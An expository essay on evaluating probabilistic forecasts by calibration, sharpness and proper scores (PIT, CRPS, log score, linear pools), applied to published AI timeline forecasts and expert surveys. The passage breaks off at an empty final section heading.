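# "Maximize sharpness subject to calibration": Gneiting's principle and the judging of AI timeline forecasts

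## The principle and the scores that go with it

A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas a point forecast names only one. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature might put a 5% chance on anything below 10°C, 50% on anything below 15°C and 95% on anything below 20°C. Meteorologists, central banks and financial risk managers work with such forecasts. They are hard to assess because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is a single number, so a temperature of 17°C would make the forecast above neither right nor wrong.

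Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed the best-known approach to this problem, which is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. A forecast should be as concentrated as possible while still agreeing statistically with what happens. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, added the qualification "on the basis of the available information set", since a forecaster's information limits how sharp a calibrated forecast can be. The principle began in weather and wind-power forecasting and has spread to machine learning, as in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). It is also relevant to disputes about AI timelines, which are probability distributions over the date when AI reaches a stated level.

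### Calibration, sharpness and the PIT

Calibration is statistical agreement between forecast distributions and outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 90% of outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals and about half fall below the forecast medians. Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so nobody can assess it from the forecasts alone. Assessing it also takes many cases, since one outcome outside a 90% interval is little evidence of miscalibration when a calibrated forecaster should see about one in ten fall there.

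Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it before the outcome is known, for instance by the width of the 90% interval.

Sharpness and calibration are each of little use without the other. Someone who forecasts a temperature range a tenth of a degree wide every day makes very sharp forecasts, but nearly all of them are wrong. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that constant base-rate forecasts like this one are calibrated, but that more refined predictions would let people fit their decisions better to their needs.

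Before 2007, the usual check on a set of forecast distributions used the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT value, p = F(x), is the probability that the forecast gave to a result at or below the actual outcome x. If the forecast put 75% on 17°C or below and the temperature was 17°C, the PIT value is 0.75. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases, so a tenth of the outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10% points, another tenth between the 10% and 20% points, and so on. Analysts therefore sort the PIT values into ten or twenty bins and look for a flat histogram.

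Departures from flatness give hints about what went wrong:

- A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, or overconfident. Too many outcomes land in the far tails.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, or too diffuse. The outcomes cluster near the center of intervals that had room to spare.
- A triangle, with the bars rising steadily to one side, means that they are biased. If the values pile up near 1, the outcomes keep coming in higher than forecast.

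### Four forecasters and one flat histogram

A flat histogram does not guarantee a good forecaster. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill showed this with an example in 2001, and Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around it. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws μ from N(0, 1) and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Here μ represents everything that anyone could know in advance, such as the present state of the atmosphere. No forecaster can remove the uncertainty that remains, which is the spread of outcomes around μ.

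Four imaginary forecasters then compete. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1), the distribution that the outcome comes from. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution N(0, 2), as someone with only historical records might. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down, with a coin toss deciding the direction. Hamill's forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's are centered correctly but have a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

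| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms are essentially flat, but for different reasons. The climatological forecaster is calibrated but uninformed. The unfocused forecaster is wrong in every round, but its upward and downward errors cancel exactly across the pooled rounds. With Hamill's forecaster, the two biased students produce too many extreme PIT values and the over-cautious one produces too many central values. Pooled together, these values differ from a uniform distribution by at most 0.0032 in cumulative probability, too little to notice in a histogram.

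An analyst who looked only at the PIT would rate the four forecasters as equals, although the ideal forecaster's forecasts are the best to act on. The four can be told apart by the width of their intervals. The climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, for practically the same coverage.

Gneiting and colleagues also suggested a further check, marginal calibration, which compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall spread of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster fail it because their average forecast is too spread out. The climatological forecaster passes, so even the two calibration checks together cannot distinguish an uninformed forecaster from an ideal one. The paper's one closing recommendation is therefore that comparisons of forecasters should routinely include sharpness.

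### Scores that combine the two

Comparing forecast widths is fair only when two forecasters are about equally well calibrated. More often, one is somewhat sharper and the other somewhat better calibrated, and a user who has to choose between them needs a single number. A scoring rule provides this number by assigning a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe, so no one can expect to gain by making a forecast more cautious or bolder.

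The simplest case is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability given to a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who says 70% for rain receives a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. To see that the score is proper, suppose that the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the other is smallest when q = p.

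The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to quantities such as temperatures, wind speeds and dates:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

Here the step function 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if the outcome x is at or below the threshold y, and 0 otherwise. F(y) is the forecast's probability that the outcome will be at or below y, so the squared difference between the two is the Brier score for that yes-or-no question. The integral adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. Since each of them is proper, so is the total.

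The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. The cumulative curve of a point forecast of m jumps from 0 to 1 at m, while the outcome's curve jumps at x. The gap between the two curves is 1 between m and x and 0 elsewhere, which adds up to |x − m|. Equivalently, the CRPS is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws.

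The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. It is proper too, but it depends only on the density at that one point, and it can penalize a forecast very heavily.

Suppose that one forecaster spreads probability evenly between 10 and 20°C and another spreads it evenly between 14 and 16°C. If the temperature is 15°C, the narrow forecast does better (lower) on both scores: its CRPS is 0.17 against 0.83, and its log score is 0.69 against 2.30. If the temperature is 20°C, the wide forecast does better, with a CRPS of 3.33 against 4.67. Its log score is still 2.30, while the narrow forecast's is infinite because it ruled that temperature out. Gneiting and colleagues remarked that the log score lacks robustness, which in practice means that one such miss makes a forecaster's average infinite, however good the later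 forecasts are. They ranked their real forecasts by CRPS.

In the simulation, both scores rank the four forecasters in the same order. The average CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused and 0.78 for the climatological. The corresponding log scores are 1.41, 1.52, 1.53 and 1.75.

The paper's real-world test compared three statistical methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy center, on the border of Oregon and Washington, from May to November 2003. One method switched between weather regimes and used data from nearby measuring towers. Its 90% intervals had roughly the right coverage and were much narrower than those of the other two methods (5.31 meters per second on average, against 6.55 and 7.51). It also had the best CRPS (0.97, against 1.12 and 1.20).

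### How far the principle is proved

Gneiting and colleagues based their practical advice on a mathematical conjecture, which they said they stated "deliberately" loosely. It holds that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. A weaker version holds that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster's forecasts are at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. If that is true, a user who prefers the sharpest calibrated forecaster will never be misled into choosing one whose sharpness is spurious.

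The 2007 paper proves only a special case. If a forecaster issues the same distribution every time and the PIT values are uniform, then that distribution's variance is at least the average variance of the true distributions. For forecasts that change from case to case, the paper gives examples in which the PIT values are uniform but the forecasts are narrower than the true distributions.

Soumik Pal, a mathematician, nevertheless published an argument that uniform PIT values are enough. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, claimed that they always force the average forecast variance up to at least the true average. The proof was wrong, and a one-page correction followed, Pal (2010), in *Amendments and Corrections*. The counterexample that goes with the correction needs only two kinds of case, equally common, with positive outcomes:

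- In one kind the forecast is F₁(x) = 1 − e^(−λx) and the truth is G₁(x) = (1 − e^(−λx))².
- In the other the forecast is F₂(x) = 1 − e^(−θx) and the truth is G₂(x) = 1 − e^(−2θx).

G₁ is the distribution of the larger of two independent draws from F₁, and G₂ is that of the smaller of two independent draws from F₂. Outcomes therefore tend to be higher than forecast in the first kind of case and lower in the second. The chance of a PIT value of p or less is p² under G₁ and 2p − p² under G₂. The average of the two is p, so the pooled histogram is flat.

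With λ = 1 and θ = 2, the forecast variances are 1/λ² = 1 and 1/θ² = 0.25, with an average of 0.625. The true variances are 5/(4λ²) = 1.25 and 1/(4θ²) = 0.0625, with an average of about 0.656. The forecaster is sharper than the ideal forecaster and looks calibrated, but is wrong every time. The same happens whenever θ² > 3λ². *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) reproduces the example but misprints this condition as θ² > 3λ³. The failed proof relied on the size of a PIT value being unrelated to the kind of case it came from, but here the two are closely related.

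Machete also objected to using variance as the measure of sharpness. Suppose that the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster puts half the probability on the lowest third of the range in one forecast and on the highest third in the next, always spreading the other half evenly over the rest. These forecasts have a slightly larger variance than the true distribution, 37/432 against 36/432, but they are sharper when measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Statisticians still don't agree on how to measure sharpness. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) derives another measure from the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality.

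The conjecture does hold under a stricter kind of calibration. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, called a forecaster autocalibrated if, across all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The ideal and climatological forecasters meet this condition, but Pal's forecaster does not, because outcomes tend to be higher than forecast when the forecast is F₁.

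The proof works for any proper score. When an autocalibrated forecaster issues F, the outcomes follow F, so the average penalty is the expected score of F for outcomes drawn from F. This depends only on F and measures its spread. For the log score it is the entropy. For the CRPS it is half the average distance between two draws from F, which is 0.56 for N(μ, 1) and 0.80 for N(0, 2), close to the simulated scores of 0.56 and 0.78. An autocalibrated forecaster's expected score therefore equals their average spread. Because the score is proper, no one with the same information can have a lower expected score than the ideal forecaster, so no autocalibrated forecaster with that information can be sharper.

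This settles the theory, but it relies on a condition that is hard to verify. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe autocalibration for real-valued outcomes as "very difficult, if not impossible, to check". A direct check would need the same forecast distribution to recur many times, and forecasters rarely repeat one exactly. Yes-or-no events are much easier to check because the whole forecast is a single probability. An analyst can group forecasts of about 30% and count how often the event happened. For continuous quantities, the PIT histogram remains the convenient check, despite the weakness that Pal's example shows.

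*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that some statisticians doubt that sharpness needs separate attention. The econometricians James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis argued in 2011 that the examples are unconvincing in a proper time-series setting if analysts also test whether successive PIT values are independent. Tsyplakov replied with a series in which each value depends on the previous one through a highly scrambled rule. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the series from pure noise, and the constant forecast N(0, 1) passes them. Someone who knew the rule could issue far narrower forecasts that were just as well calibrated, and a proper score would immediately reveal the difference. Tsyplakov did concede that a separate sharpness criterion is somewhat redundant, because a proper score already balances calibration against sharpness.

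### When calibration is imperfect

The principle helps a user choose among calibrated forecasters, but not decide whether a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who knows a lot is better than a perfectly calibrated one who knows nothing. Real choices are often of the second kind. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, argues that forecasters may have to trade calibration against information. A model with more variables can use more of the available information, but it also has more estimation error and more ways to be misspecified.

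Pohle adds a noisily informed forecaster to the simulation. This forecaster sees μ plus some random noise, takes the reading at face value, and issues a normal distribution centered on it with variance 1. The forecasts are miscalibrated, because they follow the noise too closely and understate the uncertainty. They still carry information. Pohle splits the expected score of any forecaster into three parts:

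expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score that the long-run distribution would get. Resolution is the part of that uncertainty that the information in the forecasts could remove, and miscalibration is the amount that systematic mistakes add to the score. If the score is the squared error of the forecast mean and the noise has variance 0.5, the noisily informed forecaster scores 2 (uncertainty) − 0.67 (resolution) + 0.17 (miscalibration) = 1.5. The climatological forecaster scores 2 because it has no resolution and makes no systematic mistakes.

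A strict reading of "subject to calibration" would reject the better forecaster here. In principle, that forecaster could fix the miscalibration by pulling each mean a third of the way back toward zero and widening the distribution, which would lower the score to 1.33. But that takes accurate knowledge of one's own errors, which few forecasters have. Pohle advises ranking imperfect forecasts by a proper score and using calibration and resolution to find out why one forecaster does better than another.

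The choice of score can still matter. The noisily informed forecaster beats the climatological one on squared error as long as the noise variance is below 1. The log score also penalizes the understated variance, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.69 by Pohle's formulas. At a noise variance of 0.8, the two scores therefore rank these forecasters differently, though both rank the ideal forecaster above them.

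## Is a wide AI timeline honest or too diffuse?

By Gneiting's principle, an AI timeline should be as narrow as the evidence allows. Forecasters disagree about how narrow that is. Some think the evidence supports only a range of decades and that any narrower forecast is overconfident. Others object that a wide range can hide a bad method. Some of the width in published forecasts also comes from averaging the views of people who disagree, rather than from any one person's uncertainty.

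### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that informed people have disagreed for years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected in early 2025 that AI would match a country of highly intelligent people within a few years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but Ord reckons that they do half the time.

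Ord's other reason is that individual experts have wide distributions too, even those known for short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution for when AI will match or beat the best human experts on nearly every kind of mental work. It peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

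Ord imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's distribution explained and concludes that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years", but concedes that it undersells the forecast. I think it undersells it by a lot, because Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival during the present US presidential term and 35% during the next, or 63% within about seven years. An even spread over a century would give those seven years 7%. The 80% interval is wide because the distribution has a long right tail, but half of the probability lies within five years, so whether the forecast counts as sharp depends on the measure.

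Wide distributions can also guide decisions. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value.

### Width around a bad estimate

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue with partly imaginary opponents, is the best-known attack on treating a wide forecast as a virtue. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across the board.) The dialogue's main target is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the computing power AGI would need from several biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain or in the whole of evolution, and arrived at a median arrival date of about 2050.

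When the imaginary Open Philanthropy points to its wide credible intervals, Yudkowsky answers that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". One of the bets may be right by coincidence if they are spread widely enough. In 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that AI would far surpass humans by about 2020, and he prefers that plain error to hiding behind "dignifiedly wide Very Serious probability distributions" centered on the same badly derived medians.

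The complaint is that forecasters center their timelines on an irrelevant number and rely on a wide range to protect them if it is wrong. This is not an argument for narrow timelines, since Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can narrow the date much until AGI is close, and says that "timing this stuff is just plain hard".

Another complaint can be inferred from Gneiting's principle, though it is not Yudkowsky's own. A timeline can be too diffuse because the forecaster has ignored evidence, like the climatological forecaster who never looks at today's weather. Someone who spreads AI's arrival evenly over the century because "nobody knows" makes the same mistake if current trends are evidence about the date.

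Trends in computing power and investment probably do help predict AI timelines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that they do in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, but also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. In the weather simulation, the designers knew how narrow an ideal forecast would be. Nobody knows that for AI, so a critic who calls a timeline too diffuse has to argue from the evidence.

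A timeline can be both wide and overconfident. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by the writer Scott Alexander, points out that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research had called the model overconfident because it treated core variables as single values instead of distributions. One was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and later estimates put it at about 200%. The model varied its biological comparisons, but this didn't account for a possible error in the rate of algorithmic progress. AGI could still arrive at a date that vindicates the model, but its range was too narrow given what Cotra knew, since she had said that she had studied algorithmic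 progress less than any other component.

### The charge of overconfidence

Amodei's forecast from early 2025 included the phrase "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, this leaves 5% for dates after 2030. Kokotajlo's distribution leaves almost half and Ord's about 80%, though the three are forecasting somewhat different events. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast overconfident, so a critic who calls it overconfident before the outcome is known has to show that the evidence can't support so narrow a range.

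In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) tried to do this for the statistical model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extends a trend in AI "time horizons", which the evaluation organization METR measures. A time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

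The modelers drew most inputs at random from distributions and ran many simulations, but they held two important inputs fixed. One was the starting horizon of 15 minutes. The other belonged to an accelerating curve that received about 40% of the probability, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

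4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts and however difficult the target is. titotal notes that one could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, require one of a trillion years, and still get superhuman coders before the end of 2029. At 5% the limit would be 90 months, and at 20% it would be 22.5 months, so fixing the figure at 10% hid a large part of the uncertainty.

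titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the past data. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away to never. Even the broad distributions in *AI 2027*, on this view, are "severe underestimates of the uncertainty involved".

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published later that year, agrees that many curves fit the data and corrects errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together with a few smaller improvements, these corrections moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using the inputs of co-author Eli Lifland. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The response describes such revisions as normal in a young field. That may be so, but the size of the change supports titotal's point about width, because a simulation covers only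 the uncertainties its builders put in, which don't include mistakes in the code.

The *Response* is more convincing in its criticism of titotal's alternative, which was to decline to offer a timeline and recommend plans that are robust to "extreme uncertainty". It points out that this advice is hard to follow without probabilities. Extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives the next decade 1%. It could also mean a distribution that gives some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies, which leads to different plans. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI in the next ten years, even if they never think about it.

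### How averaging creates width

Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than to combine three forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Statisticians call a weighted average of several people's distributions a linear pool. Its variance has two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

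The second part comes entirely from disagreement. Suppose one expert expects AI in 5 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and another expects it in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 5. Both distributions are normal, and each expert gets half the weight.

| Forecast (years from now) | Median | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 2 | 1.7 to 8.3 |
| Second expert | 25 | 5 | 16.8 to 33.2 |
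| Average of the probabilities (linear pool) | 10.7 | 10.7 | 2.4 to 31.4 |
| Average of the dates | 15 | 3.5 | 9.2 to 20.8 |

The pool's variance is (4 + 25)/2 + 100 = 114.5, and 100 of that comes from disagreement between the experts. The pool has two peaks, with only about 1.4% of its probability between 10 and 15 years from now. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 18% there. The median falls in this gap, at a date by which one expert is 99.8% sure that AI will have arrived and the other is 99.8% sure that it won't have.

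The last row averages the two experts' dates at each level of probability, such as their 5% points and their medians. This gives a much sharper forecast, but it is centered on a period that neither expert favors. The first expert gives the averaged forecast's 90% interval a probability of 2%, and the second gives it 20%. The same two opinions can produce a standard deviation of 3.5 years or 10.7, depending on how someone combines them.

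*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that a linear pool loses sharpness as the individual forecasts become more diverse. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved the stronger result that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is always too diffuse unless they are all identical. The paper, published in final form in 2013, extends a 2004 result by Hora and their own 2010 work on yes-or-no events.

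The pool's cumulative curve is the average of the individual curves, so its PIT value is the average of the individual PIT values. Each calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform, with a variance of 1/12. Averaging them reduces the variance unless they are perfectly correlated, so the pool's PIT values bunch toward the middle, which is the usual sign of forecasts that are too wide.

The effect can be large. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent draws from N(0, 1), and two experts each see a different draw. An expert who sees x forecasts N(x, 1) and is perfectly calibrated. Each expert's PIT value depends only on the draw that expert didn't see, so the two values are independent. The pool's PIT value is their average, which has half the variance it should. As a result, the pool's 90% intervals contain 99% of the outcomes, and its 50% intervals contain 75%. Someone who saw both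 draws would know the outcome exactly. Gneiting and Ranjan note that it is best in theory to combine what the experts know, but that forecasters usually reveal only their distributions.

The theorem assumes calibrated individuals, so it doesn't prove that pooled AI timelines are too wide. If the individuals are overconfident, the added width can bring the pool closer to calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools do well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. But according to *Forecast combinations*, a pool may stay overconfident if the experts are overconfident and also think alike.

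Strong disagreement between experts is a sign of overconfidence. In the example with 5 and 25 years, the first expert's 99% interval ends at about 10 years and the second's begins at about 12, so at least one of the intervals must miss. A calibrated expert's 99% intervals miss 1% of the time, so two calibrated experts can give intervals that don't overlap on at most 2% of questions. If experts disagree like this more often, some of them must be overconfident, and a reader has good reason to want a wider distribution than theirs.

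The distributions of the forecasters Ord cites overlap a good deal. This makes it more plausible that each forecaster is calibrated, but if they all are, the average of their forecasts is too wide. The overlap also weakens the combination of Ord's two reasons. Experts may already have widened their own distributions because respected colleagues disagree with them, so widening the result again for the same disagreement would count it twice.

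With enough past outcomes, statisticians can correct a pool's width. The beta-transformed linear pool replaces the ordinary average with

G(y) = B(wF₁(y) + (1 − w)F₂(y)),

where w is the weight on the first forecast and B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. If both equal 1, the pool stays as it was. Equal values above 1 make it narrower. Gneiting and Ranjan show that this method is flexible enough to give the PIT values the right variance. But the parameters have to come from training data, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) points out. For the arrival of AGI there are no past cases to train on, so choosing how much to narrow a pooled timeline is a matter of judgment.

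### What the surveys measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version October 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in the fall of 2023 with 2,778 respondents. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, a method called a linear pool.

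The resulting forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gives the same chances by 2037 and 2116 for the full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption by employers.

A gap of 69 years between the medians is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and can't fully explain it. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labor came after several about particular occupations, which may have changed how respondents thought about labor as a whole.

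The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's median was 17 years away and the second's was 34. The survey team did not know which version was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The width of the final curve therefore combines each researcher's own uncertainty with disagreement between researchers and the effects of wording, so it can't be read as the uncertainty of a typical researcher.

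An older survey shows how much the choice between median and mean matters. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 when the chance of AI that can carry out most human professions would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, a span of 53 years. The mean answers were 2036, 2081 and 2183, a span of 147 years, because some respondents named very late dates. Both summaries exclude "never" answers, which made up 16.5% of responses at the 90% level.

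In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, but opinion can move quickly. The survey's median date for machines that can do every task had moved from 2060 in a single year. Sarma and colleagues also report that AGI estimates on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. The width of the survey's forecast reflects what researchers knew in 2023, and a forecaster at the end of 2026 has three more years of evidence.

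## Can a forecast be scored before the date arrives?

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes over many cases, but advanced AI will arrive at most once. Most forecasters think it hasn't arrived yet, and they disagree about what would count. A critic can therefore argue that Gneiting's principle doesn't apply to AI timelines.

### The single-event objection

Sarma and colleagues make much of this case in their review for RAND. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, because no forecast of it has resolved. A record on other questions may not carry over, since someone who is well calibrated about next year's test scores may be badly calibrated about a vaguely defined event decades away. AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, while the best general forecasters have the opposite problem, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind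 of expertise against the other. They also cite a 2015 analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

The mathematics of calibration supports the objection. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a single value can fall anywhere. Suppose someone spreads their probability of AI's arrival evenly over the next 60 years, and it arrives after 4. The PIT value is 4/60, or about 0.07. A calibrated forecaster would get a value at least that close to 0 or 1 about 13% of the time, so even this early arrival would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Adding forecasters doesn't help much, because all their forecasts are checked against the same outcome.

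Unlike weather forecasts, AI timeline forecasts may also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that short timelines can attract money and talent, which may speed up development, or provoke regulation that slows it down. Their example is Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that became a target for the whole industry. If an influential timeline turns out to be accurate, its influence may be part of the reason.

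Sarma and colleagues therefore consider specific timeline predictions a weak signal and recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they could prepare for AGI the same way. Sarma and colleagues also say governments should decide in advance which developments, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, would make them revise their plans.

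This is good advice for contingency planning, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. The review says that some policies, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, make sense only if timelines are short. A government deciding how much to spend on them needs at least a rough idea of how likely short timelines are.

### What one outcome can show

A proper score needs only one outcome, as Yanagisawa notes in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023), and this is the best reply to the objection. Forecasters can calculate their expected penalty from their own beliefs, even for an event that will happen only once.

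Suppose forecast A spreads the probability of AI's arrival evenly over the next 6 years, and forecast B spreads it evenly over the next 60 years. Lower scores are better.

| Arrival (years from now) | CRPS of A | CRPS of B | Log score of A | Log score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 16.3 | 1.79 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6 | 11.7 | infinite | 4.09 |
| 20 | 16 | 6.7 | infinite | 4.09 |

A has the better CRPS if AI arrives before about year 13.5, and B has the better one after that. If AI arrives in year 10, A scores better even though it ruled that date out and B didn't, because the CRPS depends on how close the forecast is to the outcome. In that case, the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast is 7 years for A and 21.7 for B. The scores in the table are these distances minus half the average distance between two random draws from the same forecast. That half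 is 1 year for A and 10 for B.

The log score gives no credit for a near miss. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) prefer it for threats to humanity's survival, partly because it sets no limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens. Whether that is too harsh for AI timelines depends on how people use the forecast. Someone who used A to get ready within 6 years would be prepared in year 10, but using it to cancel every project that needed 8 years would have been a serious mistake.

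Either score can favor the wrong forecast. Even if B is exactly right, there is a 22.5% chance that AI arrives before year 13.5, which would give A the better CRPS, and a 10% chance that it arrives within 6 years, which would give A the better log score.

One outcome can still be useful evidence about these two forecasts. An arrival within 6 years is ten times as probable under A as under B, so their log scores differ by the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. After such an arrival, someone who had thought B ten times as plausible as A should consider them equally plausible. But one outcome is weak evidence of skill, since A's forecaster may have been lucky and may do badly on the next question.

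### Deciding when AI has arrived

These scores need an arrival date, and people may not agree on one. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers who climb into it can't say exactly when they entered, although they were clearly below it earlier.

A reader of Ord's argument objected to forecasting whether AI "could take over", because people would argue about that for years, as they have about AGI, and asked for milestones that anyone could measure. Ord replied that such milestones would answer a different question, since the forecast is meant to estimate how long people have to prepare. A date for AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs would need a second forecast to connect it to the time left to prepare. That date might also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which employers may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility.

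Ord's choice makes sense for planning, but it makes the forecast hard to score. If one judge says AI arrived in year 4 and another says year 10, A's CRPS is either 0.67 or 6, and its log score is either 1.79 or infinite. If the judges choose years 10 and 20 instead, they disagree about which forecast has the better CRPS. Forecasters could reduce the problem by publishing one distribution for a measurable milestone and another for the delay between it and the event that matters, so that at least the first gets a clear score.

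Sarma and colleagues discuss a more radical objection, that AGI isn't a single threshold. An AI system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning. If it outperforms people in 80% of fields, it may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% require. The review answers that a definition such as "better than human experts at every task" is coherent even if progress is uneven. It still recommends tracking several abilities instead of one threshold.

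### "Never" and the unit of time

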